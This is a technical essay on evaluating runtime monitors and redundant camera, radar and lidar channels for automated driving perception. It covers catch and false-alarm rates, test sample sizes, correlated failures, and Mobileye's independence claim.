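Testers can only approximate the returns for a car in traffic, because the true returns depend on everything that might happen next. The simplest approximation gives a safety score of 0 when the model is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. It gives a mission score of 0 when the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise.

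Suppose the car meets 1,000 vehicles in fog and its detector misses 50. The monitor raises an alarm for 40 of the 50 misses and for 95 of the 950 vehicles the detector finds.

| Detector | Monitor | Encounters | Safety score without and with monitor | Mission score without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the vehicle | Alarm | 40 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Misses the vehicle | No alarm | 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
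| Finds the vehicle | Alarm | 95 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Finds the vehicle | No alarm | 855 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The safety gain is 40/1,000, or 0.040, the residual hazard is 0.010, and the availability cost is 0.095. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's hazard without a monitor, here 0.050, so their sum is the same for any two monitors tested on the same data. Dividing the safety gain by the model's hazard without a monitor gives a catch rate of 80%. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs, 0.950, gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

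A monitor that raises alarms at random flags errors and correct outputs at the same rate, and some real monitors do no better. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors for a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and on copies with altered brightness. For the monitor that used the classifier's own features, they report a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. These figures imply that it caught 23% of the errors and raised alarms on 23% of the correct outputs. The other monitor, which used an autoencoder's features, caught 57% of the errors but raised alarms on 45% of the correct outputs.

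The simple scores give every error the same weight, even though misreading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit is far more dangerous than misreading a 30 limit as a 20. They also count a false alarm as only a delay, although a car that slows without cause may be hit from behind. False alarms can make a drone's emergency landing more dangerous too. In one landing system, a model proposes landing areas from an aerial image and a monitor rechecks them at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects the one safe area, the drone opens its parachute wherever it happens to be. Guerin and colleagues tested this system on 420 images. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each proposed area separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone finally came down.

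### Why unfamiliar inputs are the wrong target

Many researchers score a monitor by how well it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that score indicates how well the monitor catches a model's errors. The study paired each of three standard sets of small images, two of everyday things and one of house numbers, with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three had adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a model. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 test cases.

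The first experiment simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using labels that marked which images were unfamiliar. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also gets some familiar images wrong. It missed more errors when the images had altered quality or adversarial changes. It also rejected correct outputs. One network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, but a perfect detector of altered images would have rejected all the brightened images.

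The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the tester includes. Suppose a model gets 630 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. If the test adds 10,000 images of new kinds of object, all of which the model must get wrong, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Unfamiliar objects are rare on most roads, so 14% is the better guide for a car.

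Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two used softmax confidence and the energy score, and two more combined these scores with ReAct, which clips the network's highest internal values. The fifth used the Mahalanobis distance, and the sixth, Outside-the-Box, used the ranges of feature values recorded in training. The results depended on whether the monitors had to detect the model's errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the scores for unfamiliar images, so a team that chose from those scores could easily have passed it over.

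The experiments used small photographs rather than road scenes. Monitors that need a threshold were given the one with the best F1 score, and the experiments don't show how developers should choose it in practice. The advice to leave misclassified images out of a monitor's training data is easier to apply elsewhere. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor trained on all 50,000 learns to accept images like those 127. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average catch rate of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision (the share of alarms that are justified).

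### Rare errors and false alarms

Dangerous errors are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 frames in 10,000 contain a dangerous error. A monitor that catches 95% of them and raises an alarm on 5% of the other frames produces

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509 alarms,

of which fewer than 2% are justified. At ten frames a second, the 509 alarms come within 17 minutes. In a test set where half the frames contain errors, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be justified. Developers therefore can't carry a precision or F1 figure over from a balanced benchmark to the road.

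AUROC conceals the problem too, because it takes no account of how rare the errors are. If the monitor's scores for safe and dangerous frames follow two bell curves of equal width, the monitor above has an AUROC of 0.99. The developers can raise its threshold, but then it catches fewer errors:

| False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms in 10,000 frames | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
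| 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 1 | 77% |

The car can also wait for several alarms in a row before slowing. Suppose the ten dangerous frames form one event lasting a second, and the monitor's mistakes in different frames are independent. If the car waits for three consecutive alarms, it slows needlessly about once in 10,000 frames instead of 500 times, and it still catches 99.9% of such events. The delay is 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 6 metres at 110 km/h. Waiting for five consecutive alarms would meet the car's stricter limit of one needless slowdown in about 3.3 million frames, and would catch about 97% of one-second events.

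In practice, a monitor's mistakes tend to cluster, as the detector's misses do. A shadow under a bridge may keep triggering the monitor for two seconds. The 500 false alarms might then come from 25 shadows with 20 frames each, and waiting for five frames would remove none of them. The developers should therefore count events and kilometres instead of frames, and measure the effect of any waiting rule on continuous recordings.

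Fog is easier for a runtime monitor to detect than individual errors. A fog bank may last for minutes, so one correct alarm covers thousands of frames, and the monitor can average its measurements before visibility reaches the threshold.

In medicine, false alarms burden patients and staff. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied nurses in Thailand who used a model to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected photographs that it classified as too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Some clinics had no properly darkened room for taking the pictures. After a rejection, the system advised referring the patient to a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital on another day. Nurses found this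 frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the image. A test that counted only wrong grades would not have measured the burden of these rejections.

### How many errors a test needs

The calculation for the detector also works for its monitor, with dangerous errors in place of encounters. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent errors, the test supports a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the same claim requires 93 errors.

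The developers also have to find the errors. If the detector misses one in 20 vehicles in fog, they need about 20 encounters with vehicles in fog to find one error.

| Claimed catch rate | Errors needed, all caught | Encounters if the detector misses 1 in 20 | Encounters if it misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 1,180 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 5,980 | 299,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 2,995,000 |

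A better detector makes the monitor harder to test. At one encounter per 50,000 km, collecting even the 1,180 encounters in the first row would take 59 million km of ordinary driving. The rarity of these encounters also prevented the developers from proving the detector safe. A monitor that measures visibility avoids part of the problem, because developers can test it in any fog bank.

Developers can produce errors easily by deliberately degrading images, but those errors support a claim only about degraded images. Errors from the same fog bank also provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors. Suppose the developers collect 60 errors, ten from each of six fog banks, and the correlation between results from the same bank is 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 11 independent errors. If the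 monitor caught all 60, the result would support a catch rate of about 76%, rather than the 95% that 60 independent errors would support.

As with the detector's recordings, developers cannot test the monitor on errors they used to choose its threshold. They also need to collect new errors after retraining the detector, because the retrained detector makes different ones. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures hold only for the model and operating domain tested.

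Evidence about false alarms is much easier to collect. The developers need about 30,000 km of clear-weather driving without a needless slowdown to show with 95% confidence that the car slows needlessly no more than once per 10,000 km in such weather. Ten test cars could cover that distance in a week or two.

### Tests of whole systems

Tests on separate images can be a poor measure of how much a monitor helps a car. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on stored images had missed. Simulation also lets developers replay the same scene with and without the monitor, which they cannot do on a road.

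Guerin and colleagues did this for a car that brakes for pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the camera image and the consistency of the detected boxes, and stopped the car when either check failed. They ran the scene 53 times with simulated smoke, rain, glare, sensor faults and other disturbances, and scored the results in two ways:

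| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When assessed frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and seemed to have few drawbacks. In simulated driving, it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell mainly because the simulated car stayed stopped after braking, so a single false alarm ended the run. A car that could drive on would lose less time. The estimate of accidents prevented is rough. About 15% of the runs, or eight, would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and preventing four of eight accidents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

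Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few dangerous errors. In a 2025 comparison, Salvi and colleagues scored their rule-based monitor and four alternatives on roughly 2,300 driving images. They counted a missed vehicle as hazardous only if it was in the region directly ahead, which left about a dozen hazardous images.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
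| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Rule-based monitor | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

The rule-based monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. The neural network caught about 85%, but it also raised alarms on 77% of the other images, so random alarms at the same rate would have caught nearly as many. The test included too few errors to distinguish a weak monitor from a useless one. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 3% of images would have a 70% chance of missing all eleven errors.

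Salvi and colleagues present the low availability cost as their monitor's strength, and argue that there was little safety left to gain because they had already restricted the operating domain to reliable conditions. That argument is reasonable for the hazardous misses, but when they counted every missed object, their monitor had a residual hazard of 0.40, so two images in five contained a miss that it did not flag. Small differences in the table mean little, because the sum of safety gain and residual hazard varies between monitors when it must be equal for all monitors tested on the same images and detector.

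Even a much higher catch rate may not be enough for the car. Suppose its detector misses one vehicle in 20 and a monitor catches 89.6% of those misses in time, as the better of the two vision-language monitors did with unsafe cases in simulation. About five misses per 1,000 encounters would still not be caught in time, which is above the car's limit of one.

A monitor can also work against the safety function it belongs to. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency and runs only in a simulator. Its operating domain is a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a camera model decides whether it is a pedestrian. If the model reports one, an autoencoder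 checks whether the image resembles the training images. A reconstruction error above 0.004 cancels the braking.

The monitor is meant to stop the car from braking for a cone or a box, because braking could cause a crash behind it. But if the monitor raises a false alarm, the car does not brake for a real pedestrian, so the developers have to count false alarms as a hazard as well as a loss of availability. The monitor also cannot help when the camera model misses a pedestrian, because the monitor runs only after the model has reported one.

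Once the monitor rejects an object, the object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. If the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of pedestrian frames, independently of one another, a pedestrian in view for four seconds at ten frames a second (40 frames) would have a 33% chance of being rejected before the car arrived. Borg and colleagues switch the monitor off for objects within ten metres, where they found its results "highly unreliable". At 70 km/h, the car covers those ten metres in half a second.

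To keep its test data separate from its training data, the team trained the camera model on three human figures and tested it on three others, including a child and a construction worker. Engineers from another company ran those tests. To test the complete system, the team chose 38 scenarios from 2,754 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. The car should brake for a pedestrian in 25 of them and ignore an object such as a cube or a cone in the other 13. The team then planned to repeat the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

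Scenarios chosen this way are good at exposing faults, but they are not a random sample of traffic, so their pass rate cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on the road. Even if they were, 13 passes out of 13 would show only that the car ignores at least 79% of such objects. The objects were also plain geometric shapes, and Borg and colleagues name the limited validity of simulated negative examples as one of their main lessons.

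An aviation example had a more favourable result. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system by Cofer and colleagues in which a neural network guides a taxiing aircraft by camera. Four monitors compared the network's output with other sensors and conventional image processing, and checked whether a second model could reconstruct the image. In the experiments, the monitors prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. A taxiing aircraft can stop when the monitors raise an alarm, which makes the fallback much simpler than in flight. The strength of the claim this result supports depends on how many excursions the network would have caused. Preventing all of 20 independent excursions would support a catch rate of 86%, while supporting 95% would take 59.

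## Adding a redundant sensing channel and testing whether it fails independently

To choose a redundant channel that can detect the lorry when the camera cannot, the car's developers need to know what each sensor measures and how weather degrades that measurement. They then need to test how often the new channel misses the same vehicles as the camera.

### What each sensor measures in bad weather

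A camera records visible light, so an object must differ in brightness from its background to show up. Lidar sends out pulses of near-infrared laser light and times the echoes, which gives the distance to each point the light hits. Car radar does the same with radio waves, usually at about 77 GHz, and also gets an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm.

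| Sensor | Dense fog | Low sun and darkness | Heavy rain | Snow and dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Contrast fades with distance. | Glare hides objects, and at night it depends on lights. | Drops on the glass blur the image. | Flakes and dust hide objects and cover the glass. |
| Lidar | Echoes fade, and droplets return false ones. | Works in the dark, though sunlight adds noise. | Drops scatter some pulses. | Flakes and dust clouds can look like objects. |
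| Radar | Almost no effect. | No effect. | Loses some range. | Works through both, but wet snow on its cover blocks it. |
| Thermal camera | Contrast fades, though less in thin fog. | Works in the dark and in headlight glare. | Wet surfaces cool to similar temperatures. | Often works through thin dust, but not through a covered lens. |

Fog droplets are typically 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across. That is larger than the wavelength of lidar light and about the same as that of thermal radiation, so the droplets scatter both. Radar waves are 3.9 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a droplet, and pass through with little loss.

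Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, so a share e^(−2β*R*) survives the trip to an object at distance *R* and back, where β is the rate at which light fades per metre. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance. If a lidar can just detect a dark vehicle at 200 metres in clear air, its range in fog is the *R* that satisfies

e^(−2β*R*) / *R*² = 1 / 200².

| Visibility | Camera's sight distance, at half the visibility | Lidar's range |
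|---|---|---|
| 330 m | 165 m | 89 m |
| 100 m | 50 m | 48 m |
| 50 m | 25 m | 31 m |
| 30 m | 15 m | 22 m |

By this calculation, lidar has a shorter range than the camera in light fog and only a few metres more in dense fog. Reflective plates on a lorry would extend lidar's range, while false echoes from the droplets would reduce it. The developers should measure the actual ranges with a vehicle in a fog chamber, but lidar is not a promising second channel for this gap.

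Radar is more promising. Fog with 50 metres of visibility holds about half a gram of water per cubic metre, which weakens a 77 GHz signal by roughly 2 decibels per kilometre. An echo from a lorry 93 metres away therefore loses less than a tenth of its power. Rain weakens the signal more, because raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength. At 25 mm of rain an hour, the loss is roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, so an echo from 100 metres loses about a third of its power. Because radar echoes fade with the fourth power of distance, this shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth.

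Radar has weaknesses unrelated to weather. At a wavelength of 3.9 mm, an antenna 10 cm wide produces a beam about 2.2 degrees wide, which is 3.6 metres across at a distance of 93 metres. That is about the width of a motorway lane, so the radar may detect the lorry without showing whether it is in the car's lane or on the hard shoulder. Many car radars also discard echoes from stationary objects, because bridges, signs and drain covers produce so many. The developers must check that their radar reports a stopped lorry, the most important vehicle for the car to detect in fog.

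### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the camera misses 5% of vehicles in fog and the radar misses 4%. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.2%, which is correct only if the sensors fail independently, meaning the radar is no more likely to miss a vehicle that the camera misses than any other vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. They see no feasible way to validate independence for very reliable systems. They also see no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

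Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed mathematically why even separate development does not produce independent failures. They had programs in mind, but the argument also covers detectors. Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of situation *x*, meaning the probability that a version chosen at random from all those that developers might produce fails on it. Two versions developed separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The car does not know which situation will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average over all situations:

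P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean, (E[θ])². The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers never spoke to each other.

The difference can be large. Suppose 99% of situations have a failure probability of 0.001 and 1% have a failure probability of 0.5. Then

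E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599,

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025.

If the two channels failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of 0.00599², or 0.000036. They fail together about 70 times as often as that. When one channel has failed, the situation is probably a hard one, and there is a 42% chance that the other has failed too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails on 0.37%. Adding the second program removes little more than a third of the failures, whereas it would have removed more than 99% if the two programs failed independently.

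Adding more versions of a detector and taking a majority vote can make detection worse in hard situations. If each of three camera detectors misses 60% of lorries at a certain distance in fog, and their errors there are independent, a majority vote misses 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%.

### When different designs do better

The result of Eckhardt and Lee assumes that both versions come from the same development process and so find the same situations difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to versions built by different methods. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

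P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative if the situations that are hard for one channel are easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than independence predicts. Fog is hard for a camera and easy for radar, while a metal bridge behind the lorry can confuse radar and makes no difference to the camera. The following figures are illustrative:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Contribution to joint misses |
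|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Fog | 1% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| Metal bridge | 1% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
| Wet snow on both sensors | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000250 |

Wet snow raises the joint miss rate from about 0.000011, less than a third of the rate predicted for independent channels, to 0.00026, about six times that prediction. It occurs in only one encounter in a thousand but accounts for 96% of the joint misses. The developers therefore gain more from finding and removing the shared condition than from improving either detector in ordinary weather.

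Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. They also distinguish physical sensor failures from design faults in the processing. Using different sensors makes it less likely that one physical cause will disable both, but it gives no assurance that the two teams' software will fail on different inputs. If a very different second channel is also much less reliable, the pair may do worse than two channels built by the better method.

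Neural networks, like conventional programs, seem to make correlated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found such errors among networks that interpret images. The paper calls its results preliminary and does not extend them directly to pairs such as camera and radar, but it warns against assuming independence even when networks use different sources of data. It also suggests training networks to make their failures less correlated.

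### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption used conventional programs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification. The program had to determine from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work. Twenty-seven programs passed acceptance tests, each on a different set of 200 random cases.

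In 1984, the experimenters ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 127. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

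About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from a single teacher or course. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the common mistakes.

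Students wrote these programs, each at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. They do not claim that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that three-program systems from the experiment, which decided by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were less reliable than some single programs. A team can expect a second channel to help, but it has to measure how much its own pair of channels improves reliability.

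### Common causes to look for

Shared difficulty is one reason for joint failures, and shared equipment is another. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For the car's camera and radar, the developers should look for at least six common causes:

| Common cause | How it can defeat both channels | How to look for it |
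|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wet snow covers the camera's glass and the radar's cover. | Apply ice, snow and dirt to the sensors in a climate chamber. |
| Mounting | A knock bends a bracket that carries both sensors. | Compare both sensors' alignment with surveyed targets after a knock. |
| Power | A dip in one supply restarts both. | Lower and cut each supply in turn. |
| Timing | A clock fault gives both channels old data. | Inject delays and frozen frames. |
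| Training labels | Boxes from the camera serve as labels for the radar data. | Check the labels against vehicles at known positions. |
| Fusion software | One fault discards correct reports from both. | Replay recorded reports for which the right response is known. |

Detectors for two physically different sensors can still share some errors if one detector labels the other's training data, which is easy to overlook. A team may use the camera detector to label radar data because labelling it by hand is slow. Wherever the camera detector missed a lorry, the radar data is then labelled as empty road, and the radar's network learns to ignore the lorry's echo.

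*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independent sensor failure as a fair assumption in some isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds a camera but radar keeps its range. It warns that the assumption can fail when software delays or corrupts the data before fusion, or when a calibration fault shifts a sensor's position while the sensor still appears healthy. A radar turned by one degree places a lorry 100 metres away about 1.7 metres to the side of its true position, which may be enough to put the lorry in the next lane.

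Fusion software can also fail when the sensors work. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Lidar then kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The fusion software gave priority to first one sensor and then another, and because the classification kept changing, the car never worked out her path. Both sensors had detected her, so counting missed detections would not have revealed this fault, and developers also have to test what the car does with the sensors' reports.

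### Counting joint misses in matched recordings

To measure dependence, the developers need recordings in which both channels observed the same vehicles at the same time. They also need a third source for the vehicles' true positions, such as satellite receivers on staged lorries. Suppose they record 1,000 vehicles in fog with these results:

| | Radar finds the vehicle | Radar misses it | Total |
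|---|---|---|---|
| Camera finds the vehicle | 922 | 28 | 950 |
| Camera misses it | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

If the camera and radar failed independently, we would expect both to miss the same vehicle in two of the 1,000 encounters (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04). If the encounters were also separate events, the chance of twelve or more joint misses would be less than one in 100,000. The radar finds 96% of all vehicles but only 76% of those the camera misses, and the safety case must use the lower figure.

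The next step is to sort the encounters by condition. For example, wet snow might have been falling in 100 of them. In those, the camera missed 32 vehicles, the radar missed 36, and both missed 12, close to the 11.5 joint misses that would be expected if the sensors failed independently within that group. In the other 900, the camera missed 18, the radar missed 4, and they never missed the same vehicle. Wet snow then explains the dependence, and the developers can heat the radar's cover or forbid automatic driving in wet snow. If joint misses are still more common than expected within every group, there is another cause, perhaps in the labels or the software.

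Without the third source, this test gives a misleading result. A team that only compares the two channels sees 922 vehicles that both found, 28 that only the camera found and 38 that only the radar found. A standard formula estimates that both missed 28 × 38 / 922, or about one. The formula assumes that the channels fail independently, so it hides the shared failures that the team is looking for. Knight and Leveson made the same objection to testing two programs by checking that they agree, because the programs also agree when both make the same mistake.

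Matched recordings don't reduce the number of encounters needed for a proof. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most one in 1,000, the developers again need about 3,000 independent encounters with no joint misses. They could instead show that the radar misses at most one in 50 of the vehicles that the camera misses. For that, they need 149 vehicles that the camera missed, and the radar must detect all of them. If the camera misses one vehicle in 20, collecting 149 misses also takes about 3,000 encounters.

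Reliability engineers often describe dependence with a single figure, such as β in the beta-factor model, which is the share of each channel's failures that comes from common causes. If each channel misses one vehicle in 50 and β is 10%, common causes alone make both miss one in 500, compared with one in 2,500 if all failures were independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) mentions this model and similar ones, and warns that their dependency parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. A team that takes β from another industry's handbook would be assuming the quantity it needs to measure.

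### Early fusion or separate channels

So far, each channel has produced its own list of vehicles. With early fusion, one network combines the camera and radar data into a single list, so weak evidence from both can add up. Suppose a distant lorry raises each sensor's signal two standard deviations above the noise, the noise in the two sensors is independent, and the developers accept one false alarm in 1,000 checks. A car that acts when either of two separate channels reports a lorry will detect 19% of such lorries, while a car that averages the two signals before deciding will detect 40%.

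However, early fusion leaves no second output to fall back on. If the network was trained mostly on clear scenes, it may depend on the camera and treat a radar echo without a matching shape in the image as noise. That would make the radar least useful in fog, when the car especially needs it. The developers can test for this by pairing blank, frozen or foggy images with good radar data and measuring how many vehicles the network still finds.

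*Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018), from ETH Zürich, argues that sensor fusion improves accuracy and robustness but provides no redundancy when a sensor fails. In its race car, the camera and the lidar each estimate the colour and position of the track markers, so the car can continue if either fails. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar case for road vehicles, using the examples of mud on a camera lens and metal plates in the road that interfere with radar. A system that merges the data from both sensors has overlapping views, but they are not independent.

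A car can use both designs. A fused network could follow traffic, while a separate radar channel with its own software could be limited to braking. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a separate safety channel could be simpler, because it need not tell a lorry from a bus and could put a generous safety margin around every object. They doubt that current methods could provide credible assurance for it, but still see value in layers that are not fully assured. Nuclear plants place a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown, so the shutdown system has to act less often. Similarly, a fused network that handles most fog well would leave fewer cases for the radar channel.

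### Mobileye's claim

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has based its safety argument on separate sensing channels. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the approach. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, and a production car would combine the two.

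Mobileye expects separate sensing channels to need much less validation data than a fused system. A 2018 Ars Technica article, *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*, explains the calculation. Mobileye concludes that if each channel makes a serious sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, both will do so together no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. It therefore proposes to validate each channel on tens of thousands of hours of data. For a fused system, one Mobileye page puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of hours, while *AV safety demands true redundancy* puts it at millions.

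This approach lets Mobileye test its camera channel on recordings from customers' cars, and a car that loses one channel can keep driving on the other. Updating the camera software also doesn't invalidate the separate evidence for the radar and lidar channel. But the billion-hour figure depends on the channels failing independently, which the white paper supports with an argument about physics. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it makes cameras miss objects and lidar report false ones, so the white paper concludes that "the approximate independency is still likely to hold".

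The claim about lidar is doubtful. Fog weakens true echoes as well as producing false ones, and in the calculation above a 200-metre lidar reaches only 31 metres when visibility is 50 metres. Beyond that distance, camera and lidar both miss the lorry, and the channel depends on its radar. In an EE Times interview quoted by Ars Technica, Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but found it hard to believe that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the argument requires. He wanted someone to demonstrate that independence. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid added that the software combining the channels can fail too.

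How often both channels err together depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. In a simple model, each channel has a one-in-30,000 chance of an error in any given hour. If the errors are independent, both channels err in the same hour once in 900 million hours on average. If both channels' errors all fall within the worst 1% of hours, each channel's chance of an error in those hours rises to one in 300. Even if the errors are independent within those hours, both channels then err together once in 9 million hours on average.

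It takes about 90,000 hours without an error to show that each channel meets its limit, which agrees with Mobileye's "tens of thousands". A test with so few errors provides almost no evidence about whether errors coincide. To show with 95% confidence that at most one camera error in 100 coincides with an error in the other channel, Mobileye would need 299 camera errors with no coincidences. At one camera error per 30,000 hours, that takes about 9 million hours of recordings made by both channels at once, so recordings from camera-only cars would not count. Even this would only support a rate of one joint error per 3 million hours, not one per billion. Separate channels could still require less testing than hundreds of millions of hours, but Mobileye makes the stronger claim that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' chances.

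### When the channels disagree

In the matched recordings above, the channels disagreed about 66 of the 1,000 vehicles. A designer has to decide in advance what the car does when they disagree. Some systems can safely stop or switch off. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two programs control the signals, and any difference between them turns the lights red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the two programs that control the slats and flaps disconnects the system, and the crew can land without it. A car at 110 km/h has no equivalent safe state, because braking hard unnecessarily may cause a collision from behind.

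Some disagreements between sensors end by themselves. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues that a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames should not count as having failed if the error has no effect on safe driving. Waiting a few frames before acting on a disagreement therefore removes many conflicts, just as it removes brief false alarms from a monitor, but the vehicle travels a few metres in that time.

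If the sensors keep disagreeing, the car can check whether one of them has been performing badly. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) measures how often each sensor misses objects that the others report and how often it reports objects that they do not, then compares these rates with the sensor's normal ones. The simulated tests covered a motorway with overlapping radars and a junction with two lidars, and each measurement lasted five seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels 153 metres in that time, so the check can identify a faulty sensor but is too slow to decide whether to brake for the next lorry. The method also assumes that only one sensor is faulty.

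For that immediate decision, the developers can compare missed vehicles with needless slowdowns. Suppose the radar falsely reports an object once every 1,000 km, and the car meets one vehicle about every 50 km in dense fog. Over 1,000 encounters, or 50,000 km of fog, braking on the radar's report alone makes up for 38 of the camera's 50 misses and causes 50 needless slowdowns. This is worthwhile unless about three in four needless slowdowns lead to a collision as bad as the one avoided.

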